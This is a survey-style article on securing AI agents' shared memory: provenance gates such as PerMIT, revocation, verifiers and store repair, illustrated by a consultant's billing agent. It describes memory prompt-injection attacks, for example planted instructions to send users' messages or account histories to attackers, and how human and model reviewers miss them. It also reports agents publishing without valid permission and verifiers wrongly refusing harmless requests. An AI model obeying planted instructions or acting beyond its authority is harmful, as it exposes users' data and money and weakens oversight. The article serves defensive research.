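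Calibration on ordinary entries also doesn't carry over to an attack. An attacker can choose the kind of false entry that gets a high score, and the consultant couldn't predict this from her record of honest mistakes.

Her store is unlikely to produce enough verified cases for precise thresholds, so she would do better to set rules by the kind of evidence. The research sub-agent can use any entry it is allowed to read as a starting point for further research. In chat, she can see untrusted entries with their sources and decide for herself whether to trust them. The billing agent should pay only to an account number that she typed or verified, and only if no newer entry contradicts it. The email with Norwood Print's new details would then delay the payment but couldn't redirect it.

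## Requiring confirmation before stored data triggers an action

The billing agent should pay only to an account number that the consultant typed or verified. Read permissions can't enforce this, because the agent is allowed to read every account number in the store. A wrong entry does little harm until an agent acts on it in a way that is hard to undo. An agent might pay the wrong account, email a client's plans to an address in an old note, or delete a folder of contracts because it read on a web page that they were out of date.

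Surapani and colleagues argue that every tool call needs its own authorisation decision, based on both delegation and provenance. Delegation determines what authority the agent has, and provenance determines whether the content behind the call may trigger it. A system can make this decision with fixed rules, such as MemLineage's check on sensitive actions or MAP-Graph's thresholds. It can instead hold the action until a person or another model has confirmed the value it depends on.

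### CaMeL and FIDES

This approach grew out of work on prompt injection. In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. One plans the work and calls tools, and it passes untrusted text around by reference without reading it. The other reads the text but has no tools.

Two systems from 2025 developed the idea. CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, tracks where each value came from, applies rules about which values a tool may receive, and can request the user's confirmation. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels data and includes a formal model of how the labels restrict an agent. It can hide untrusted tool results from the planning model, or let a separate model extract answers from them in a fixed format.

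Protecting an agent from being misled by what it reads can also stop it from getting work done, because useful plans often depend on what the agent finds along the way. According to Jiang and colleagues, the versions of CaMeL tested on AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark of dynamic tasks, had zero utility.

### A change of bank details at PerMIT's gate

PerMIT, a design by Jiang and colleagues, applies this separation to memory but lets the agent change its plan in response to any confirmed data. It treats data as trusted only if the user typed it, or if she or a verifier acting for her confirmed it.

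Suppose Norwood Print really has changed banks and emailed its new account number, but the store also contains the false number from the stranger's website. The consultant types, "Norwood Print has new bank details. Pay its July invoice to the new account."

1. **Storage.** When the email arrived, PerMIT stored it as untrusted. The protected model, which does the planning, received only an acknowledgement.
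2. **Search.** The protected model asks for Norwood Print's new account number. A separate reader model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted entries.
3. **Reference.** The protected model receives an opaque reference to the result, such as "h3". It would get the same reply if the search had found nothing, so the reply reveals nothing about the store.
4. **Tool call.** The protected model calls the payment tool with h3 as the account number. A reference always triggers the gate, even if the hidden value matches one that is already trusted.
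5. **Display.** The gate lists the candidates, which may include both the emailed number and the one from the website. For the candidate under review, it shows the exact value, the channel it came through and the consultant's instruction. It marks any other claims about the source as unverified.
6. **Decision.** If she rejects the value, the payment doesn't happen. If she accepts it, the store keeps a trusted copy for use with the payment tool, and the tool receives exactly the number she saw. The original entry stays untrusted.

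If the amount comes from an emailed invoice, it has to go through the gate too.

The website's number no longer looks as if one of her own programs had established it. But the gate doesn't show which number belongs to Norwood Print, so she still has to find out, preferably by phoning the supplier on a number that didn't come from the email.

PerMIT would also let a payment to the old account go ahead without confirmation, because the consultant typed that number in March and typed values need none. If her instruction had been just "Pay Norwood Print", the agent could have used the old number without asking her to confirm it. She would still need her rule that a newer contradicting entry pauses the payment.

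### What PerMIT guarantees

PerMIT's first guarantee is that a sensitive tool, such as the payment tool, receives only values that the user typed or that she confirmed, character for character, for that tool.

The other guarantee is that hidden text can influence the agent only through what appears at the gate. Suppose two runs have the same typed instructions, starting point, timing and random choices, but different untrusted entries in the store. If the gate shows the same things and receives the same decisions in both, the protected model behaves identically. An attacker can still get a convincing false number displayed at the gate.

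Both guarantees assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and displays values faithfully. The guarantee about actions also assumes that whoever accepts a value intends it for that tool. This assumption can fail if a person is careless or a model is mistaken. Jiang and colleagues checked the proofs for a single user's memory with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Their check doesn't show that a product built from the design follows it.

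Researchers found a flaw in someone else's defence, a policy in a benchmark's code that should have blocked outgoing email once an agent had read untrusted text. The email search tool recorded the untrusted read in one part of the program, but the sending tool checked another. With GLM-5, 2 of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two set-ups, although the policy would have stopped them if applied correctly.

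PerMIT's confirmations also cover less than a user might expect. An accepted value is approved for a tool, with no restriction on how the agent uses it there:

| What acceptance doesn't fix | What the agent could then do without asking again |
|---|---|
| Position in the call | Use "2000", which she confirmed as an invoice number, as the amount |
| The other values in the call | Send the £2,000 she approved for a printer to a courier whose account she approved for a £40 payment |
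| Task and purpose | Use an account she confirmed for a refundable deposit to pay a disputed invoice |
| Time | Pay the same account next year, after the supplier has closed it |

The agent may also put a confirmed value into a web search, because by default PerMIT doesn't require a separate confirmation for tools that only fetch data. A stricter setting prevents this. Louck's TMA-NM ties each approval to a single use in a particular action, which deals with all four rows of the table but means asking the user more often. That seems worthwhile for payments, so the consultant's gate should require her to approve the supplier, account, amount and invoice together.

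### Results on Trojan Hippo

Trojan Hippo, a 2026 benchmark by Das, Piet and colleagues, tests an email assistant with a memory. An attacker emails an instruction, which the memory stores. When the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health in a later session, the instruction causes the assistant to send the user's message to the attacker.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with the harmful text already in memory. They let the agent work normally, and also tried to pass the attacker's address directly from memory to the email tool. Each cell in the table gives the usefulness score followed by the attack success rate. The usefulness score is a harmonic mean over seven kinds of task, so it falls to zero if the agent fails completely at any of them.

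| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary similarity search, no defence | 82 / 0% | 67 / 10% | 54 / 80% | 99 / 20% |
| The same, with sending blocked after untrusted reads | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |
| PerMIT, gate accepts everything | 96 / 0% | 91 / 10% | 90 / 10% | 86 / 0% |
| PerMIT, gate always decides correctly | 96 / 0% | 91 / 0% | 90 / 0% | 86 / 0% |
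| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 90 / 0% | 87 / 0% | 89 / 0% | 79 / 0% |
| PerMIT, small Qwen model (2B) decides | 80 / 0% | 77 / 0% | 67 / 0% | 73 / 0% |
| PerMIT, small Qwen model (4B) decides | 77 / 0% | 78 / 0% | 50 / 0% | 80 / 0% |

Blocking all sending made the assistant useless for at least one of the seven kinds of task, though its ordinary average across them was still 47–67%. PerMIT kept far more of the assistant's abilities. It even scored higher than the undefended assistant on three of the four models, but it also searches memory differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the gate. With GPT-5.4, usefulness fell from 99 to 86 even when the gate made no mistakes.

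The zero success rates are weaker evidence for the verifiers than they seem, because a gate that accepted everything still let through at most 10% of attacks, leaving the verifiers little to catch. In some cases, the reader model had already refused the harmful text or left it out. Each set-up had only 20 test cases, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. No one tuned the attacks to fool the verifiers, and Jiang and colleagues list this as an open question.

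### Confirmations from many users

Asking every user to confirm every value would waste a lot of effort when many of them need the same one, so PerMIT lets confirmations accumulate. Suppose several hundred businesses share a memory of suppliers' details, including Norwood Print's new account number. Each business that confirms the number for its own payment adds one endorsement. In the main configuration, ten endorsements for the same tool make the entry "community-confirmed", and other businesses can then use it without confirming it themselves.

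A valid rejection stops the entry's progress and flags it as disputed. The next eligible users who need the entry form a panel of up to 31. Twenty acceptances clear it, and twelve rejections remove it from the shared memory. In the meantime, anyone can still use the entry after confirming it personally.

An attacker could register false businesses and have each of them endorse a false number. Let N be the number of endorsements required, f the number of false identities, and q the chance that an honest reviewer spots the problem. The chance that the entry is promoted without any rejection is at most:

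(1 − q)^(N − f)

With N = 10, q = 0.6 and two false identities, eight honest reviewers would all have to miss the problem, and the limit is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. With six false identities, it rises to 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. With ten, the attacker doesn't need any honest reviewer to miss the problem. Requiring more endorsements offers no protection if new identities are easy to create, so the scheme depends on a reliable way of checking who is joining.

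The panel gives the attacker another route. In the example with two false identities, one of them eligible for the panel, this brings the overall limit on the attacker's chance of success to about 0.9% per attempt. Because an attacker can try again, PerMIT also limits submissions. An attacker could also use false identities to reject good entries and keep them from spreading, so PerMIT limits rejections as well.

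The formula also assumes that q is a minimum that holds regardless of what earlier reviewers decided. But if all the reviewers run the same model, one convincing page may fool them all. In simulations, such correlated mistakes increased the risk of both promoting false entries and removing good ones.

Sharing did save effort in a simulated community of 120 users. Each needed 2.36 fewer confirmations on average, a reduction of 38%.

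Jiang and colleagues also ran communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents without human involvement. The agents worked on telecom support tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, wrote down what they learned, and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers submitted 12 entries containing direct attacks, and none became community-confirmed. Twelve is a small sample, and the test didn't measure whether individual agents accepted any of the entries. Every agent in a community used the same model family, the setup in which shared mistakes are most likely.

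They then gave the knowledge from the 90-agent communities to new agents:

| Model | No shared knowledge | Community-confirmed entries | All shared entries, without the community filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.799 | 0.882 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.792 | 0.885 | 0.896 |
| GLM-5 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The scores measure how much of each task the agent completed. Pooled across all four community sizes, community-confirmed entries produced statistically reliable gains for Claude and Kimi but not for GLM-5. Banking tasks, where agents could already look up most of what they needed, showed no detectable gain. Unfiltered entries produced the highest scores with every model, though the researchers didn't test those differences statistically. Waiting for enough endorsements probably withholds some useful knowledge, and this comparison included no attacks, so it couldn't show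 the benefit of waiting.

The consultant has no community to draw on for her own records. Letting her four programs vote wouldn't create one, because they read the same store and may all repeat the same mistake.

### Removing permissions after a protected read

PerMIT controls which stored values may go into an action. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet, which Silverlock describes, is mainly meant to keep protected data from leaving. When an agent requests protected data, the software holds the response and removes the permissions the policy lists for that kind of read. The agent receives the data only after every checkpoint has confirmed the new limits.

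Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers every night. At first, it may fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team. The report is protected, so requesting it removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to follow the instruction, but both the tool software and the network block it. The agent can still post its summary, but only as a status and totals, with no free text that could hide an account history.

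The same rule also blocks legitimate reports. The agent was given the support permission so it could report real discrepancies, but it can't report one after reading the data that reveals it. No one can restore the permission during the run. A person or an authorised system has to start a new task, and any protected data passed to that task normally keeps its restrictions. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will also refuse harmless actions, but gives no measurements of how often.

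For the consultant, the rule could stop the orchestrator from emailing Norwood Print once a client's budget is in its context. This would also stop it from asking for a quote, so she could have one task collect the quotes and a later task compare them with the budget.

An agent with memory may start a run with protected data already in its context. Silverlock's design checks restored memory before the run begins. If the data's classification is unknown, the run starts with restricted permissions or doesn't start.

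None of this protects the billing agent from a false account number. Reading supplier details and sending payments are both part of its job, so it would keep both permissions.

### Human verifiers

A person asked to confirm an action can know things that aren't in the store, such as what a supplier said on the phone yesterday. But people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users, of whom only three said they read permission prompts carefully and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

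Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with its programming agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model reviews the commands, blocked 89%.

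Having both wouldn't have helped much. The testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining its decision to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it matches ordinary use, where people approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts.

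People did better in Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. The action descriptions were plain, the session was short, and unwanted actions were common enough to keep participants alert. Some of the extra actions were harmless, so approving them wasn't always a mistake.

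Silverlock argues that constant prompts teach people to click without reading, and recommends asking for human approval only on the few decisions that deserve it. Yan's results give this only limited support. When a model cleared eight routine actions and left participants to decide on the other ten, they approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than people who saw all 18. Another group wrote their own rules in advance but set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask me", then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

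The kind of confirmation request may matter more than the number of requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives a person something to judge, which a single command often doesn't. This is a good reason for the consultant's gate to show the whole payment, with the old account number beside the new one.

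### Model verifiers

A model that reviews actions doesn't get tired, and Anthropic's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. But the reviewing model may read the same attacker-written text that misled the agent, and that text can mislead it too.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test automatic review with 72 prompt injections, trying each one ten times. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without a reviewer and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, so the review stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since updated the review. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so this result is little evidence of how well the reviewer works.

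In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, auto mode's reviewer missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. The miss rate depends heavily on the cases tested. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used requests that were ambiguous about what the agent was allowed to change, and found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported for auto mode.

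Model verifiers also refuse legitimate requests. When the four agent models in the PerMIT table served as their own verifiers, they wrongly rejected 9–14% of harmless requests at the gate. The two small Qwen verifiers rejected 8–32%, and the larger wasn't consistently better. For the consultant, a wrong refusal means a late payment, which can annoy a supplier but usually costs less than paying a thief.

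These tests mostly involved actions that a careful reader could recognise as suspicious. But neither a model nor a person can tell that an account number is false from its text alone. Checking bank details requires an accurate outside record, like the staff directory in Kwon's tests.

The consultant could use a model to screen requests and reject obvious frauds, but not to approve a new bank account. The billing agent would leave any new or disputed account until morning. Her suppliers rarely change banks, so she would get few of these requests, and each would be worth a phone call.

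She can also test whether her approval step catches errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers incorrect proposals that are blocked even if approved, and recording how long reviewers take to approve requests and how often they refuse. Her software could occasionally show her a wrong account number for a supplier she knows. If she approves it, her billing agent is still effectively running without supervision.

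## Revoking a caller and repairing the store

Suppose the consultant discovers in June that her research sub-agent has been copying details from unreliable websites. In a single-user store, she would find the bad notes and delete them. A shared store needs three separate operations:

- **Ending a caller's access.** The sub-agent can no longer read or write, but its old entries stay where they are.
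- **Withdrawing a source.** Nobody may rely on a particular web page or note any more. The caller that saved it may have done nothing wrong and can keep its access.
- **Dealing with derived entries.** Summaries may still contain claims from the withdrawn source, or from the caller that lost its access.

She won't always need all three. If she replaces a reliable agent with a newer one, she should end the old agent's access but keep its notes. If a supplier withdraws a price list, she should withdraw the list and check any quotes based on it, without revoking anyone's access.

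### Permissions that change during a task

A permission checked only at the start of a job can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Suppose the trade-fair job starts at 11:00 with a token that lasts until 12:30, and the consultant cancels the job at 11:40. If the software checks permission only at 11:00, the orchestrator can keep emailing suppliers for another 50 minutes.

The permission can also run out without anyone revoking it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that another agent may already have spent the full amount authorised for a task. Two purchasing agents that may each buy one item can both stay within their own limits and together exceed the limit for the task.

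Telling the agent about the change helps, but it isn't enough. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose authority changed while they worked. A GPT model given a tool for checking the current status used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. But the tool couldn't reveal some kinds of change, including the withdrawal of the grant itself.

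In another test in the paper, agents read an approval that was no longer valid by the time they published. When the system checked only that the resource was unchanged, three of five models published to production without permission in all four of their runs. None did so under the paper's full protection, which checks authority when the agent acts.

The consultant's software should therefore check the current permission before every read, write and payment. In Silverlock, when a task's permissions shrink, each checkpoint also discards its cached decisions, the software around the model cancels old work or lets it finish, and the network closes open connections or authorises them again.

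### Sub-agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the sub-agents it started. This is how the orphaned instances in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* arise. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) traces the problem back about forty years, to programs that lost control of work they had started on another computer.

A comparison in *Airlock* (2026) shows that agent frameworks offer only partial help with stopping agents. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a run, but not a synchronous tool call (one the program waits for) that is already under way. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message carry on. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, lets an operator cancel one task at a time, with the warning that "success is not guaranteed".

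Even a successful cancellation can leave work pending. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the local process has exited. The job appears to be over, but a worker on another machine can still act on a message queued there before the cancellation.

The proposed remedy gives each grant a version number. In the consultant's case, if the trade-fair grant is at version 7, revoking it raises the number to 8. Every service that can do something consequential then installs a fence, a check that refuses new requests made under version 7, however long they have been waiting. If a service can't show that its fence is in place, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

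In the tests, neither cancellation alone nor retiring the old version without a fence stopped an action that was already scheduled. Doing both stopped it, even after a restart. All 17 tests gave the expected outcome, but none involved a real outside service, so they check the protocol's logic rather than its performance in a live system.

When an orchestrator's grant is revoked, a sub-agent it started may also be working on another job. Zhu and Wang let that work continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a current grant that doesn't depend on the revoked one. Shutting down everything the orchestrator started would be simpler, but it would also stop the other job.

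### Repairing the consultant's store

The research sub-agent has written 40 entries. Other programs have derived 12 summaries from them, and 3 of those summaries also have another source. The consultant repairs the store in six steps.

1. **Stop the credential.** She revokes the sub-agent's credential and any tokens obtained with it, and has the store refuse writes still waiting in a queue. She also pauses the billing agent, because it might otherwise pay someone at 2 a.m. using a bad entry.
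2. **Find everything the caller wrote.** A search by writer returns the 40 entries. She should also look for entries that the sub-agent changed but didn't create. Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory makes this possible by recording the agent and time of every change.
3. **Follow the links.** The software adds every entry that has a suspect parent, then repeats the search until it finds nothing new. Suppose the first pass finds 10 summaries based directly on the notes, and the second finds 2 more based on those summaries. The suspect set grows from 40 to 50 and then to 52, and a third pass adds nothing.
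4. **Block their use.** The store withholds all 52 entries from every agent, including entries that may be true.
5. **Recheck those with independent support.** She confirms that the other source for each of the 3 summaries doesn't itself come from the sub-agent or the same websites. The software then writes new summaries from those sources alone.
6. **List the actions already taken.** She searches the activity log for payments, emails and other actions that used any of the 52 entries.

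Step 5 replaces the old summaries because another source may support only part of a summary. One summary gives Norwood Print's two-week lead time for banners along with the false account number. An old quote from the printer confirms the lead time but doesn't mention the account. Releasing the summary because the quote supports part of it would put the false number back into use.

| Entries | Number | Result |
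|---|---|---|
| Written by the sub-agent | 40 | Withheld, though she can verify a useful fact and enter it herself |
| Summaries with no other source | 9 | Withheld |
| Summaries with another source | 3 | Withheld, with 3 new summaries in their place |

The list in step 6 doesn't undo the actions on it. She can ask the bank to return a payment and warn a client about a mistaken email, but as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes, revoking access can't recall information somebody has already received. The list will probably include actions that a bad entry didn't influence, since an agent may have had the entry in its context without using it.

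### What missing records cost

| If the store never recorded | She can't reliably |
|---|---|
| Who wrote each entry | Separate the sub-agent's 40 entries from everyone else's |
| Each entry's parents | Find the 12 summaries, or tell which 3 have another source |
| When each entry was written or changed | Choose a backup from before the trouble began |
| Which entries each action used | List the payments and emails that need checking |

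A text search for the false account number would find exact copies but miss a summary such as "use the new account", which omits the number. Restoring an old backup would remove the bad entries along with all the good ones written since.

*MemAudit* (2026) offers a partial substitute when an agent has already done something harmful. It estimates how much each memory contributed to that behaviour, looks for entries that fit oddly with the rest, and ranks the suspect entries for removal. Removing them substantially reduced attack success in two settings based on MINJA. But the method starts from observed harm, so it may miss a false account number that no agent has used yet.

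Looking for suspicious content works poorly. *memorywire* (2026) describes a recovery test with 30 planted entries. It scores a repair as follows:

recovery score = harmonic mean of (bad content removed, useful content kept) × resistance to the bad content returning

Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest of the seven procedures, at 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of planted entry, including laundered and dormant ones, but not those entangled with useful content. A set of content detectors scored 0.036 because the planted entries were plausible false statements. The best procedure relies on the source field in the paper's own memory format, so an independent comparison would be useful.

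### Deleting descendants or withholding them

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original entry left as much of its content in the summaries as doing nothing, within the margin of error. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned material, deleting them, and replacing them with a marker each removed the remaining content completely.

The consultant therefore has to deal with all 52 entries, but she can withhold them instead of deleting them, which lets her reverse a mistake. Such mistakes were common in *MemSecBench* (2026), which tested 24 combinations of memory software, agent software and model. Repairs removed the planted content in 86.3% of poisoned cases, preserved the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Wang and colleagues' MAP-Graph, which blocked every action in its revocation tests, marks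 the descendants of a revoked source and keeps them for audit.

Marking a memory as invalid has no effect unless the store enforces the mark when an agent searches. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Two of the set-ups, Graphiti and a version of Mem0 with its default filter switched off, marked the old policy as invalid but still returned it as the top result in every scenario. In 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), agents running on nine models then took the unsafe action that the old policy allowed.

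| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Checking the action after the model chooses it | 18.1% |
| Withholding marked entries in the store | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the model saw both policies without the mark and couldn't tell which was outdated. In Mem0, a single setting determined whether the mark was enforced or ignored.

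The systems also often failed to create the mark. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change of policy as ordinary text, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also didn't show the calling program which entries it had marked. The consultant should therefore mark the 52 entries by identifier instead of telling an agent to remember that they are wrong.

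Some designs let suspect memories fade instead. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious records while reinforcing harmless ones, which could help when the two are hard to tell apart. But *Always-On Agents* warns that a query can still retrieve a weakened record. If that record contains a false account number, a single retrieval could cause harm.

### Whether the agent recovers

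An agent can still give a wrong answer after a repair removes every bad entry. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that misread a button labelled "Attach to Private Task" as "Add to Private Task" and stored the mistake in three memories. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent produced the same wrong label again. Wiping the whole memory led to a different wrong answer because the agent lost useful context. The paper's own method deleted the three memories, replayed the affected steps and wrote correct replacements. This is one worked example, but it supports rebuilding the consultant's three summaries instead of only removing the old ones.

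Ouyang and Hou tested a narrower kind of recovery with MemLineage. When an agent tries to make a payment using an account number that came from an untrusted source, the gate looks for a trusted value, such as the account number on a verified bill. If it finds one, it replaces the untrusted value and retries the payment; otherwise it refuses the payment.

The researchers tested the replacement method on the six AgentDojo banking cases in which MemLineage's gate stopped every attack. The agent completed the user's task in five cases with this method and in two without any defence. The paper gives conflicting figures for simply refusing the payment, four of six and two of six, so it is unclear how much the replacement method improves on refusal. When the researchers made the agent trust whatever its tools returned, it completed four of six tasks with the replacement method. Removing the untrusted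 text and asking the agent to try again also resulted in four completed tasks, but this approach blocked 31 calls, compared with four for the replacement method.

The researchers supplied the trusted values themselves, but a real system would have to get them from a source such as a bank or a verified contact list. The method also corrects the payment but not the store, so the next agent could still retrieve the false number.

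### Audit logs and the right to erasure

Withholding data doesn't satisfy someone who wants it deleted. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) notes that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay". *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion for this purpose as removing the matching content and every later message derived from it.

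An append-only log such as MemLineage's serves the opposite aim by keeping the record of a deleted entry as evidence. The two aims conflict less if the log doesn't contain the entry's text. MemLineage's log holds only a hash of each entry's identifier and signature, so a store could erase the text and still show that the entry existed. Silverlock likewise argues that a useful activity log doesn't need to capture every prompt and response. But a log can still show who did what for whom, and Silverlock points out that such records remain subject to privacy and retention rules.

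Backups are harder to repair because an operator may be unable to rewrite old ones. *Forget the Lineage* addresses this with cryptographic erasure, in which the store encrypts its entries and destroys the keys to any that must be erased. Nobody can then read the message, the entries derived from it, or any copies in backups. The guarantee covers only memory use that the software can observe, so a tool that reads the store by another route could leave a copy behind.

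The safest version treats everything in the model's context as a source of the new entry, so forgetting any one source erases the entry. If an entry has f source messages and users ask to forget a share p of all messages, its chance of surviving is about:

(1 − p)^f

If p is 1%, an entry written from four messages has about a 96% chance of surviving, while a summary that draws on 200 messages has about a 13% chance. The paper therefore advises developers to keep the context small when an agent writes to memory. Counting only the sources that seem to have influenced an entry would save more entries, but the paper says a system that does this shouldn't claim to erase derived data.

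Product descriptions can overstate what a deletion command erases. SuperLocalMemory's one-command deletion, advertised as supporting GDPR requests, deletes what the software has learned about the user's behaviour but not the stored memories.

If one of the consultant's clients asks her to erase a budget, she should follow the entry's links to find every copy before she destroys any keys. If she first deletes the entry along with its identifier and links, its figures could remain in a summary that she can no longer trace. Once she has found every copy, she can erase the text and keep a minimal record of the deletion for as long as the law allows.
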